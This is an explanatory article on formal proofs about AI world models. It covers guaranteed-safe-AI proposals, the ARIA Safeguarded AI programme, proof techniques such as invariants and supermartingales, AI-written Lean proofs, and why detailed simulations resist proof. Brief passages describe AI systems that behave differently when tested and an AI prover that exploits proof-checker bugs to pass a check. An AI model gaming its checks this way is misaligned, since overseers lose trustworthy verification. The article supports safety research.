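# Formal proofs about the predictions of world models and their limits for AI safety

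## What would it mean to prove something about a world model's predictions?

A world model is a mathematical or computational description that predicts what follows from an action in a given state. Weather forecasters, epidemiologists and aircraft engineers have used such models for decades. Some AI safety researchers now propose that an AI system be allowed to act only after a computer has confirmed a mathematical proof that, according to the world model, the action keeps events within limits people have set in advance. The proposal extends formal verification, in which engineers prove that a chip or program meets its specification instead of relying on tests alone. Formal verification has worked well for microprocessors and some small, critical pieces of software, such as the operating-system kernel seL4. It is much less clear whether it can work for a model of a power grid or a hospital,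 especially one learned from data.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual terms for this proposal. It describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states precisely, in the model's own terms, which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier establishes whether, or how probably, the specification holds in the model. The world model should cover every future effect of the AI system that matters to the specification and, where feasible, should err on the side of including too many possible outcomes rather than too few.

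### The form of the claim

Suppose a world model describes a water tank that holds 100 units. The model allows between 0 and 5 whole units to flow in each hour, and the drain removes 8 units an hour when open. An automatic controller opens the drain whenever the level is above 80. The state, meaning everything the model records about the world at one moment, is just the water level. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100. The verifier must prove that the tank does not overflow in the next 24 hours, from any starting level up to 80 and with any permitted inflow each hour.

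In general, let F(s, a) be the set of states the model allows after action a in state s, and let π be the rule by which the AI system picks its action. A rollout is one predicted future, a chain of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, in which each state after the first is one that F allows given the previous state and the action π picks there. The claim has the form "the specification holds for every rollout from every permitted starting state". The tank model lists possible inflows without giving their probabilities, which computer scientists call nondeterminism, so a proof has to cover them all.

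Many models contain probabilities, and the claim to be proved is then a limit on the probability of harm. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme, Dalrymple (2024) asks for a guarantee that the probability of an unsafe rollout stays below some limit p for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. Chance events inside the model count towards p. Anything the modellers cannot assign a probability to is covered by the "for every" condition, so the limit must hold even in the worst case. Specifications can also be subtler than a water level. One of Dalrymple's examples limits the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing, which requires the model to predict what would have happened if the controller had not acted.

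Testing some rollouts provides much weaker assurance than a proof. The tank has six possible inflows in each of 24 hours, which gives 6²⁴, or about 4.7 × 10¹⁸, sequences from a single starting level. A computer that ran a billion of them every second would need about 150 years. A tester can therefore check only a sample. The results can still support a statistical claim about other sequences, provided that the sample resembles what will happen later. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an autonomous car that covers a million miles without an intervention, from which they infer a failure rate probably below one in a million miles. By the usual statistical standard, zero failures in a million miles gives 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about three per million. The inference also fails if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars.

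For AI systems, it is especially doubtful that test conditions resemble conditions of use. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, and users bypassed its safety measures within a day. Attackers search for inputs that cause failures rather than sampling at random, and a system that can recognise a test may behave differently during it. Dalrymple adds that users build deployed models into larger automated systems, which expands the range of operating conditions far beyond any finite list of test questions. A proof covers every case within the model rather than a sample. Unlike a road test, which takes place in the real world, it gives a model-relative guarantee, one that holds if the world behaves as the model describes.

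Proofs about a program alone fall short in a different way, because they cover only its inputs and outputs. An engineer could prove that the tank's control program sends the "open" command whenever the sensor reads above 80. If somebody then connects a second pipe that brings in 10 units an hour, the tank overflows even though the program still meets its specification. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish specifications over "input-output relations" from specifications over "input-outcome relations", and the second kind needs a world model. Input-output proofs can still establish useful properties, such as that small changes to an image never change a classifier's answer. But as Dalrymple observes, no physical kind of safety can be stated this way, since injury and overflow are events in the environment.

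### Simulators, networks and programs

A world model can be incomplete as long as it predicts what would happen after a given output from the AI in enough detail to express the specification. A coarser model often makes the specification easier to write and the proof easier to find, but its predictions are somewhat less accurate. What anyone can prove about a model depends heavily on how it was made.

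Engineers write some models by hand, including those behind aircraft controllers, self-driving cars, and the simulators that scientists use for epidemics and particle physics. These models are attractive because the modellers know what they assumed and where the assumptions stop applying. But Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people can hand-write models accurate enough for very complex systems such as human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems.

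The alternative is to learn the model from data, typically by training a neural network to predict the next state from the present state and an action. Such networks can be accurate where nobody knows how to write the rules down, but many learning methods are prone to confident errors in situations unlike their training data. A Bayesian approach could in principle remedy this by keeping a distribution over candidate models, weighted by how well each explains the data, so that disagreement among the candidates indicates uncertainty. Computing that distribution exactly is usually infeasible, so researchers approximate it with further neural networks or with sampling.

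In a third approach, language models write the world model as a program. This is often a probabilistic program, in which some steps are random choices and each run yields one possible outcome. The program can be readable because the language model learned from code that humans wrote for other humans to read. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the main difficulty to be getting such programs to predict accurately.

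For a proof, the lack of labels on a neural network's internal quantities matters more than the mathematical differences between a network and a program. A network is a definite function, and Dalrymple sees no theoretical obstacle to including one in a formal language. But a specification such as "nobody is injured" has to refer to something in the model's state. If the model is hand-written or takes the form of a program, somebody can point to the relevant variable.

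Dalrymple and colleagues arrange world models on a ladder, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and in the design of the AI system. |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator. |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough weight to specific human-made models. |
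| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited. |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena, with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws. |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world. |

A sound abstraction is a simpler model that provably allows every behaviour of a more detailed one. Level 0 has no model because nobody has stated the assumptions. Level 5 has none because the claim needs no assumptions, which is possible only if it does not depend on how the environment behaves.

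An ordinary neural simulator is at level 1 on this scale. Programs written by language models could reach level 2 or 3, or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. The paper puts hand-written models at level 4 or 5, which seems generous. Experts usually check a careful engineering model of an aircraft against theory and measurement but don't formally derive it from physics, so it fits the wording of level 3 better. The paper itself calls the computational complexity of producing and verifying physics-based models immense. It also allows mixtures, such as a strong model of a system's own machinery and a weak one of the people around it. For human behaviour, it suggests a nondeterministic model that lists what a person might do, so that the verifier checks every item on the list.

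### How strong a guarantee

Verifiers are also ranked on a scale from 0 to 10. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee. Levels 1, 2 and 3 use improvised tests, standard test sets and randomised test templates, respectively. At level 4, an automated tool searches for inputs that make the system fail, and at level 5 it can also see the system's internal states. Levels 6 and 7 use methods that would eventually cover every possible input if they ran for ever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite run. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure, relative to the world model, is no higher than the stated figure. A formal proof that failure cannot happen is the case where that figure is zero. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for humans to read.

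Dalrymple and colleagues count levels 8, 9 and 10 as strong guarantees. They see little practical need for level 10 where a formal proof exists, because people can rely on a proof checker instead of reading the proof themselves. A proof checker is a small trusted program that confirms each step and may be only a few hundred lines long. Their definition of "guaranteed safe AI" also includes weaker guarantees, such as those that are correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, so a project described by that term need not aim for a strong guarantee. The British programme, for example, aimed at world models on levels 2 to 4 and verifiers on levels 7 to 9, and a level 7 verifier falls just short of strong.

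### From provable programs to a model of the world

The idea took its present form in 2023, from two directions. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a long-standing writer on AI risk, started from software in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They proposed that powerful AI should run only as proof-carrying code, a 1990s idea in which a program comes with a proof that it meets its specification, and that chips, laboratory machines and drones should reject any other code. Much of the appeal is that proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so an untrusted AI can do the searching. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that the deployed systems would generally be ordinary code. Neural networks would discover the algorithms, and other tools would turn these into code, because the workings of the networks themselves seemed too messy to verify.

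They went further and called this the only path to controllable AI with general human-level ability. Part of their argument rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement that is true under every interpretation of a set of axioms has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, they reason, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable adversary may find it. For a finite machine this is right in principle, since checking every state would itself be a proof. With a large world model, the practical question is whether any proof is short enough for anybody to find or store, which the theorem does not address. By the time of *Provably Safe AI* (2025), Tegmark's own work had settled on AI-written, formally verified code, with the messaging app Signal as a test case.

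The other starting point was the world itself. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, was then promoting a plan called the Open Agency Architecture. AI systems somewhat short of general human ability would help scientists build a very large formal simulation of the world from the scientific literature. Humans would review the simulation, and developers would then train an AI inside it and verify there that the AI avoided catastrophic outcomes. Dalrymple thought this would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. The plan depended on several conjectures, three of which directly concern the proof. The first was that the simulation could be precise enough for good behaviour inside it to ensure good behaviour outside, yet require little enough computation to train an AI in it. The second was that people could write down requirements sufficient to exclude disaster. The third was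 that it would be possible to prove bounds on those requirements in a simulation of that size. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Tegmark, Omohundro and Dalrymple wrote with others, combined the two approaches in 2024 and replaced the single grand design with the ladders described above.

### The ARIA programme

The largest attempt to put the idea into practice has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with Dalrymple as its first director. At the launch, ARIA (2024) described the goal as a "gatekeeper", an AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed guardrails by combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. Dalrymple's thesis divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to answer a common objection. Technical Area 1 would build the languages and tools, in answer to the objection that nobody can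 formally specify safety in the real world. Technical Area 2 would develop the machine learning, in answer to the objection that a provably safe system could not compete on performance. Technical Area 3 would apply the results, in answer to the objection that nobody would adopt them.

The programme was more modest than the 2023 plan, promising a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as electricity balancing or clinical trials, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Suitable domains had to be "known in principle" and "predictable in principle", so that the difficulty would come from the number of components rather than from missing science or chaotic dynamics. These criteria exclude many of the settings where a world model is hardest to build.

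Technical Area 2 was meant to be the centre of the machine-learning effort. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, it would have given £18 million to one non-profit organisation, after a first phase in which up to five teams spent three and a half months on full proposals. On 28 November 2025, ARIA announced that it had stopped the selection. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. A dedicated team now looked much less valuable to him, because general-purpose models would probably soon gain "by default" many of the abilities it was meant to develop. He also said that he would more likely than not have selected no team.

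According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA dropped the next funding call for cyber-physical uses, in which software controls physical processes, and turned Technical Area 3 towards cybersecurity. ARIA explains that the programme had hoped to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that was much safer than a general chat service, on the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available, but that faster progress had falsified this hypothesis. Existing projects could run to their scheduled end. In one, a team from the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the biopharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes. ARIA reports that this work produced the models and a set of promising applications, but has not reported a safety proof from it so far.

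In spring 2026 Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, succeeded him as director. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), the handover was normal practice, since directors typically serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, and Dalrymple had served almost three. A second programme thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, followed in May. It moves the £18 million into an open-source toolkit with which large numbers of AI agents would write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann adds a reason not given in the 2025 interview: timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme now has only two technical areas, tooling and applications, and is due to finish at the end of 2027.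 Under its current call, teams would build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs under stated assumptions about the attacker, and a separate team would then try to break it.

ARIA's reasons concern timing, politics and where money does most good. They do not include a finding that proofs about world models fail, and because the main machine-learning phase never began, the programme did not test such proofs on the scale it had planned. The expectation behind the first cancellation is mildly encouraging for proof search, because general models that get better at mathematics will find more proofs. It is less encouraging for the world models themselves, because skill at proving does not supply accurate descriptions of patients or electricity customers.

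Now that the programme has turned to cybersecurity, its successes there will provide little evidence about grids or epidemics, where most of the difficulty comes from the environment. In cybersecurity, the "world" consists largely of the machine's own instructions plus assumptions about what an attacker can do. Verified software has already succeeded in this setting. Ammann points to a project of the US defence research agency DARPA in which components such as seL4 withstood professional attackers, on systems that included a manned helicopter.

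Two remarks in the new thesis about what can be proved are more informative than the stated reasons. Ammann writes that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable", and she instead proposes certificates that a machine learns and a simple program checks. For scientific models of climate, epidemics or the economy, she suggests that verifiers may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness.

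## How can a finite proof cover every possible future?

The water tank described above had too many possible inflow sequences to run one by one, but the number was finite. A slightly more realistic tank has infinitely many. Suppose it holds 100 litres and takes in any amount from 0 to 10 litres a minute, including fractions. A drain removes 15 litres in any minute that starts with the level at 80 or more, and otherwise stays shut. The level starts at 80 or less. The claim is that the tank never overflows, however long it runs.

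No computer could try every possible inflow for even one minute. But two cases are enough for a proof:

- If a minute starts with the level below 80, at most 10 litres come in, so the level ends below 90.
- If a minute starts with the level between 80 and 90, at most 10 litres come in and 15 go out. The level falls by at least 5 litres and ends at 85 or less.

Either way, if the level is at most 90 at the start of a minute, it is also at most 90 at the end. The level starts at 80 or less, so it is at most 90 after one minute, therefore also after two, and so on. Within each minute it never rises above 100, even if all of that minute's water arrives before the drain removes any. We can prove this without following any particular future, because we only need to check what can happen in a single minute, and mathematical induction extends the result to every later minute.

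### Invariants

"The level is at most 90" is an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no permitted step can make false. The method works for any model that moves in steps. As before, F gives the states the model allows next, and π picks the action. A set of states I proves the system safe if it meets three conditions:

1. Every permitted starting state is in I.
2. If s is in I, then every state in F(s, π(s)) is in I.
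3. Every state in I satisfies the safety specification.

Conditions 1 and 2 keep every rollout inside I forever, and condition 3 ensures that staying inside I is enough for safety. None of the three conditions involves a sequence of steps, so the proof holds for futures of any length. It also holds when the model is nondeterministic, because condition 2 covers every step the model allows.

The hard part is usually finding I. For this tank, the specification itself works, since a level of 100 falls to 95 or less in the next minute. Now suppose the sensor is slow, so that the drain responds to the level one minute earlier. If the level was 50 a minute ago and is 95 now, the drain stays shut and the level can reach 105. No rollout reaches this state, because the level cannot rise by 45 litres in a minute. But condition 2 applies to every state in I, including unreachable ones, so "the level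 is at most 100" is no longer an invariant.

The tank with the slow sensor is still safe, and we can prove it with the invariant "the level is below 100, and it is below 90 unless it was at 80 or more a minute earlier". Suppose this holds at the start of some minute. If the level a minute earlier was under 80, the drain stays shut, but the level is now below 90 and so ends the minute below 100. It can end at 90 or more only if it started the minute at 80 or more, as the invariant requires. If the level a minute earlier was 80 or more, the drain is open and the level falls by at least 5 litres, to below 95. It can then end at 90 or more only if it started the minute at 95 or more, which also satisfies the invariant. The check takes only simple arithmetic, but somebody had to notice that the proof needed a fact about the previous minute. In a model with thousands of variables, a useful invariant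 may have to relate many of them in this way.

### Continuous time and chance

Many physical models have no steps. They consist of differential equations, which give the rate at which the state is changing at each instant, so there is no "next state" for an induction. A barrier function does the same job. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state x and has these properties:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every permitted starting state.
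- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- Wherever B(x) = 0, B is falling, whatever disturbance d the model permits. If the equation of motion is dx/dt = f(x, d), this means ∇B(x) · f(x, d) < 0.

B changes continuously as the state moves, so for the system to get from a starting state to an unsafe one, B would have to reach zero and then rise. The last property rules this out. For a tank with a continuous inflow of up to 10 litres a minute and a drain that removes 15 litres a minute whenever the level is 80 or more, B can be the level minus 90. At a level of 90, the tank loses at least 5 litres a minute, so the level cannot rise past 90. The proof doesn't require solving the differential equation, which is often impossible for realistic models.

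If the model contains probabilities, an absolute guarantee is often simply false, because a long enough run of bad luck will defeat almost any safeguard. The tool for bounding the probability of failure instead is a supermartingale, a quantity that does not rise on average. Suppose a function V has these properties:

- V(s) ≥ 0 at every state.
- V(s) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of V after one step is no greater than its present value.

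Then the probability that a rollout starting at s₀ ever becomes unsafe is at most V(s₀). To see why, freeze each rollout at the first unsafe state it reaches. V stays constant once a rollout freezes and does not rise on average before that, so its expected value after n steps, E[Vₙ], is at most V(s₀). Let pₙ be the probability that a rollout has become unsafe within n steps. Those rollouts contribute at least 1 × pₙ to the average, and the others contribute at least 0. Hence

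pₙ ≤ E[Vₙ] ≤ V(s₀).

This holds for every n, so it also holds with no time limit. Mathematicians call the result Ville's inequality.

Suppose a tank's level rises by one litre each minute with probability 1/3 and falls by one litre with probability 2/3. The run ends if the tank empties and fails if the level reaches 100. Let V be 2 raised to the power (level − 100), which equals 1 when the level is 100. A rise doubles V and a fall halves it, so the expected value of V after a minute is (1/3)(2V) + (2/3)(V/2) = V. The probability of ever filling the tank from a level of 80 is therefore at most 2⁻²⁰, slightly less than one in a million.

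The bound is sensitive to small changes in the model. Suppose the run continues after the tank empties, with the level staying at zero whenever it would have fallen further. At zero the level can only stay or rise, so V rises on average there, and given unlimited time the tank is certain to fill. We can still bound the risk over a limited time. If the expected value of V rises by at most c in a step, the same argument shows that the probability of failure within n steps is at most V(s₀) + cn. Here c is about 2.6 × 10⁻³¹, which is too small to matter in the lifetime of any tank. In a system with a larger c, cn could become the main part of the bound.

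If a model has both probabilities and nondeterminism, the condition on V must hold for every choice the model leaves open. This gives the kind of worst-case limit Dalrymple asks for.

### Finding a proof and checking it

Most of the certificate for the basic tank is a single number, 90, and for the barrier function and the supermartingale it is a short formula. Finding the number or formula takes insight or a lot of trial and error, but checking it takes routine algebra. For example, 85 would fail the check because the tank can go from 79 to 89 in one minute.

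A proof assistant lets a computer check a proof once the user has written the definitions, the claim and the proof in a formal language. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean is a large system, but a small part of it, called the kernel, checks the proofs. Tegmark points to an even smaller checker for the Metamath language, which takes 350 lines of Python.

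A proof checker applies the same rules whatever the source of a proof, so a correct checker accepts only valid proofs. This is why Tegmark and Omohundro could leave the search for proofs to an untrusted AI.

An extreme example is the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published on 20 November 2026. He found it with the company's AI model Claude, and it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, serious work began on 6 October and reached the proof on 16 November. One independent checker took about 28 minutes to check it, and another took just over three. A day after the release, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in the result, although nobody could have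 read the code in that time.

### AI-written proofs by late 2026

Until recently, finding formal proofs took too much work for most purposes. Hales gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, whose formal proof took about 20 work-years and ran to some 500,000 lines. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. used AI to formalise the prime number theorem, but people had to step in whenever the system got stuck. In March 2026 it announced a formal proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions, which was later cut from 500,000 lines to about 200,000. In September Anthropic announced a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, which its AI had written in 11 days.

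Anthropic reports that several early attempts at the Fermat project failed because the AI agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a Columbia University platform that maintains a graph of theorem statements from which they choose what to prove next. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* gives a total of about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500.

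Useful provers are also available outside the largest laboratories. The French company Mistral reports that its free model Leanstral 1.5 solves 587 of the 672 university competition problems in the PutnamBench test (The Decoder, *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks and catches real bugs*).

Proofs about software are closer to what a safety case needs. De Moura said in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that verifying a program used to cost ten times as much as building it, so only critical areas such as cryptography could justify the expense. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by Keane Lucas and colleagues, describes the largest attempt so far to change this. Working with the verification company Theorem, they used Claude to prove security properties of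 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points and total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or about 750,000 lines per entry point. On average, each entry point took more lines than the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, though line counts are a poor measure of difficulty because AI-written proofs tend to be long-winded.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned each test into a formal specification and then wrote a proof. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the compiled program exits normally on every specified input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. Testing could not cover every possible file of that size,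 because the number of such files has more than 150 million digits. Rocq, an older proof assistant, checked the proofs. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, the work also exposed bugs that testers had missed for years, including one in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

These proofs already contain a small world model. They describe compiled code running on a RISC-V processor, an open design with published rules, under a simplified version of Linux, and they cover only single-threaded programs. Anthropic stresses that verified software can still have bugs, because each proof covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions written into it. The project is strong evidence that AI can now produce long proofs about large, precisely described artificial systems. It provides much less evidence about hospitals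 or power grids, where nobody has a complete set of rules to start from or an existing test suite that defines what should never happen.

### What people must still trust

Proof checkers are programs, so they can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers. Lean accepted the invalid proof because its kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Within three days another researcher had reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so someone could have used the same bug to "prove" that any tank, reactor or AI system was safe. The developers had a fix one hour after the report.

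Checking a proof with a second, independently written program is a common precaution, but it did not help at first. Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a checker written in another programming language, by exploiting an unrelated bug there. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot exclude that the AI had seen the report of the nanoda bug. This case is uncomfortable for AI safety because an AI that searches hard for anything the checker will accept may find a flaw in the checker instead of a proof, even if nobody intended it. A system that benefits from passing the check has even more reason to look for such flaws.

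Lean's developers have since reduced this risk considerably. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under close human supervision, together with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still contain errors, so a second version, con-ron, is written in Rust and goes through a different compiler. For the Riemann proof, the Lean community ran both checkers and several others on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. After checks like these, an undetected error in the checkers is probably one of the smaller risks.

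Errors in the statement being proved are harder to prevent, because a proof checker cannot test whether the statement matches what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. This error would be found quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. Other mismatches are harder to notice. OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers in October 2026, many with Lean code. According to Buzzard, the code for about 38 of the 290 formalised results does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

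Some statements are also very long. The Riemann Hypothesis is a definition in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which experts have examined carefully. By contrast, the company Axiom announced an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. This makes sense in mathematics, where a garbled version of a true theorem is usually false and so has no proof. But a proof is poor evidence that a safety claim is stated correctly, because a mistake that leaves out a hazard or narrows the range of inflows makes the claim weaker and easier to prove.

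Translating a system into formal language causes a related problem, because the system then has several descriptions that may disagree. Anthropic and its partners built FlashProve, a prototype that proves which language model produced a given reply, and proved the protocol's main properties in Lean. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code agree. People have to compare them by hand. An engineer who verifies a Lean version of a grid simulator would face the same task, because the proof applies to the original simulator only if the two versions match.

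A valid proof can also be vacuous, meaning that it is true only because it covers no real case. Suppose the modeller of the tank writes that the next level always equals the present level plus the inflow. They then add that, from 80 upwards, the next level equals the present level plus the inflow minus 15, but forget to restrict the first rule to levels below 80. No number satisfies both rules, so from 80 upwards the model has no next state and every rollout stops. "Every next state is at most 90" is then trivially true at those levels. The proof would succeed even if the drain did nothing, and every checker would rightly accept it.

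The modeller has simple defences. They can ask for further proofs that at least one starting state exists and that every state has a successor. They can also ask for a proof of something plainly false, such as that a level starting at 80 never exceeds 50. If the prover succeeds, the model is broken. Altered definitions are harder to catch by machine. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by a little-known author called Sonny, presents seven small Lean files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the seven use altered definitions or types and pass every automated check, so only a person who reads the definitions will notice.

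### What cheaper proofs change

When an AI can find proofs quickly, formal verification no longer takes years of expert labour, which was one of the oldest objections to it. Proofs also become easier to maintain. In the software project, Claude repaired bugs it had found and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs. People revise a world model whenever new data arrive, and the old proof may not apply to the revised model. Being able to prove the claim again overnight could therefore matter as much as the first proof. An AI can also propose many candidate invariants and discard those that fail. These abilities do not help with a claim that has no short proof.

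Deciding what to prove remains difficult, although AI is improving at this too. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known bugs in which a program breaks a rule it is supposed to keep (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, 2026). In one method, the model tried to write an informal proof that the code was correct and looked for where the proof failed. This exposed all 21 bugs when the researchers told the model the rule, but only eight when it had to infer the rule from the code. In a separate test of ordinary code review without the rules, Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 bugs and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one. Part of that gain may come from memory, since the newest models recalled most of the bugs made public before 2025. But Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised, while Sonnet 4.5 found none of them.

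AI also does well at writing specifications for small programs. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) report in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* that Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8 per cent of the problems in the CLEVER test. But in both studies, the code or the problem description already contained most of what the AI needed to know. A model of a hospital gives the AI less information about which outcomes patients and staff would accept.

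For a world model, the statement to be proved includes the model itself. The Riemann Hypothesis takes one line to state and 17 million lines to prove. A claim about a grid may instead have a long statement and a short proof, because describing the grid takes many thousands of lines while the invariant is short. Better provers do not reduce how much description people must review, and AI reviewers can help only as far as people trust them.

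People also learn very little from a proof that nobody has read. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said he did not yet understand the Riemann proof, although he expected to be satisfied by it because a computer had checked it. Anyone who follows the two cases in the tank proof can see that safety depends on the drain removing more water than the inlet supplies, and so knows what to maintain. If proofs are easy to produce, an engineer can recover some of this insight by asking for a new one at each higher inflow limit. The engineer will get a proof for limits up to 15 litres a minute, but none exists above that because the water can keep rising with the drain open.

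## Why does a detailed simulation resist proof?

The tank is easy to reason about because its state is one or two numbers and its rules fit in a few lines. For a hospital, a power grid or a human body, modellers usually gain accuracy by adding detail, which makes proof harder in four ways. A single run of the simulation can take too much computation. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Some true safety claims probably have no short proof. Small errors in the starting state can grow until exact prediction fails. These problems often occur together but have different remedies, and better AI provers help with only some of them.

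### The cost of one rollout

*Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) simulates one of the simplest living things, the bacterium JCVI-syn3A, which biologists have stripped down to fewer than 500 genes. The simulation covers a complete life cycle of about 105 minutes in three dimensions. According to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026), each run took four to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), and the 50 runs used 15,000 GPU hours in total.

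Because each run takes 300 GPU hours, even testing provides only weak evidence. By the standard applied earlier to the autonomous car, 50 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate in the model is below about 6 per cent. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the team would need about three million runs without a failure, which would take a single GPU about 100,000 years.

The computation required rises steeply with the level of detail. An earlier model of a related bacterium divided the cell into 28 modules and solved each one separately for every second of the cell's life. Simulating one division took ten hours on a 128-core cluster, according to *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*. The newer model adds realistic positions but still averages over the motion of individual molecules. Even so, its cell cycle matched the real one to within two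 minutes on average, according to Yates (2026) in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*.

Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023) modelled the same bacterium in closer to atomic detail in *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*. They built a starting state from 561 million beads, each standing for a handful of atoms, but standard software had difficulty handling a system that large and they had not yet run the simulation. Such simulations typically advance about 20 femtoseconds (20 millionths of a billionth of a second) per step, so one cell cycle would need some 3 × 10¹⁷ steps. Even at an optimistic thousand steps a second, that would take about ten million years. *Recent advances in modeling and simulation of biological phenomena* (2026) describes the same trade-off across the field, where larger or more spatially detailed simulations can cover less time.

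A proof may still be possible, since an invariant makes it unnecessary to run the model, as with the tank. Omohundro likewise argues in online discussions that simulation is only one way to reason about a system. Suppose the claim is that the cell never contains more phosphorus atoms than it started with plus those it has taken in. If every reaction in the model conserves atoms, an engineer can prove this for every rollout by checking the reactions one at a time, without computing any rollouts.

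But few safety claims follow from a conservation law. Whether a drug stops a cell from dividing depends on how most of the cell's parts interact, so an invariant for that claim may have to relate a large share of the model's variables. Each state of the bead model has more than three billion positions and velocities. Such invariants are also harder to find because each rollout takes a lot of compute, and engineers and AI provers often discard bad candidates by looking for a rollout that violates them.

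### Too many states

A model with 300 on/off variables has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible states, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Just 30 measured quantities, each recorded to one part in a thousand, have 10⁹⁰ possible combinations. Computer scientists call this rapid growth in the number of states the state explosion.

A detailed simulation prevents the most direct proof of safety, which lists every state the system can reach. A program begins with the permitted starting states, adds every state that can follow in one step, and repeats this until nothing new appears. If the finished list contains no unsafe state, it is an invariant and the proof is complete.

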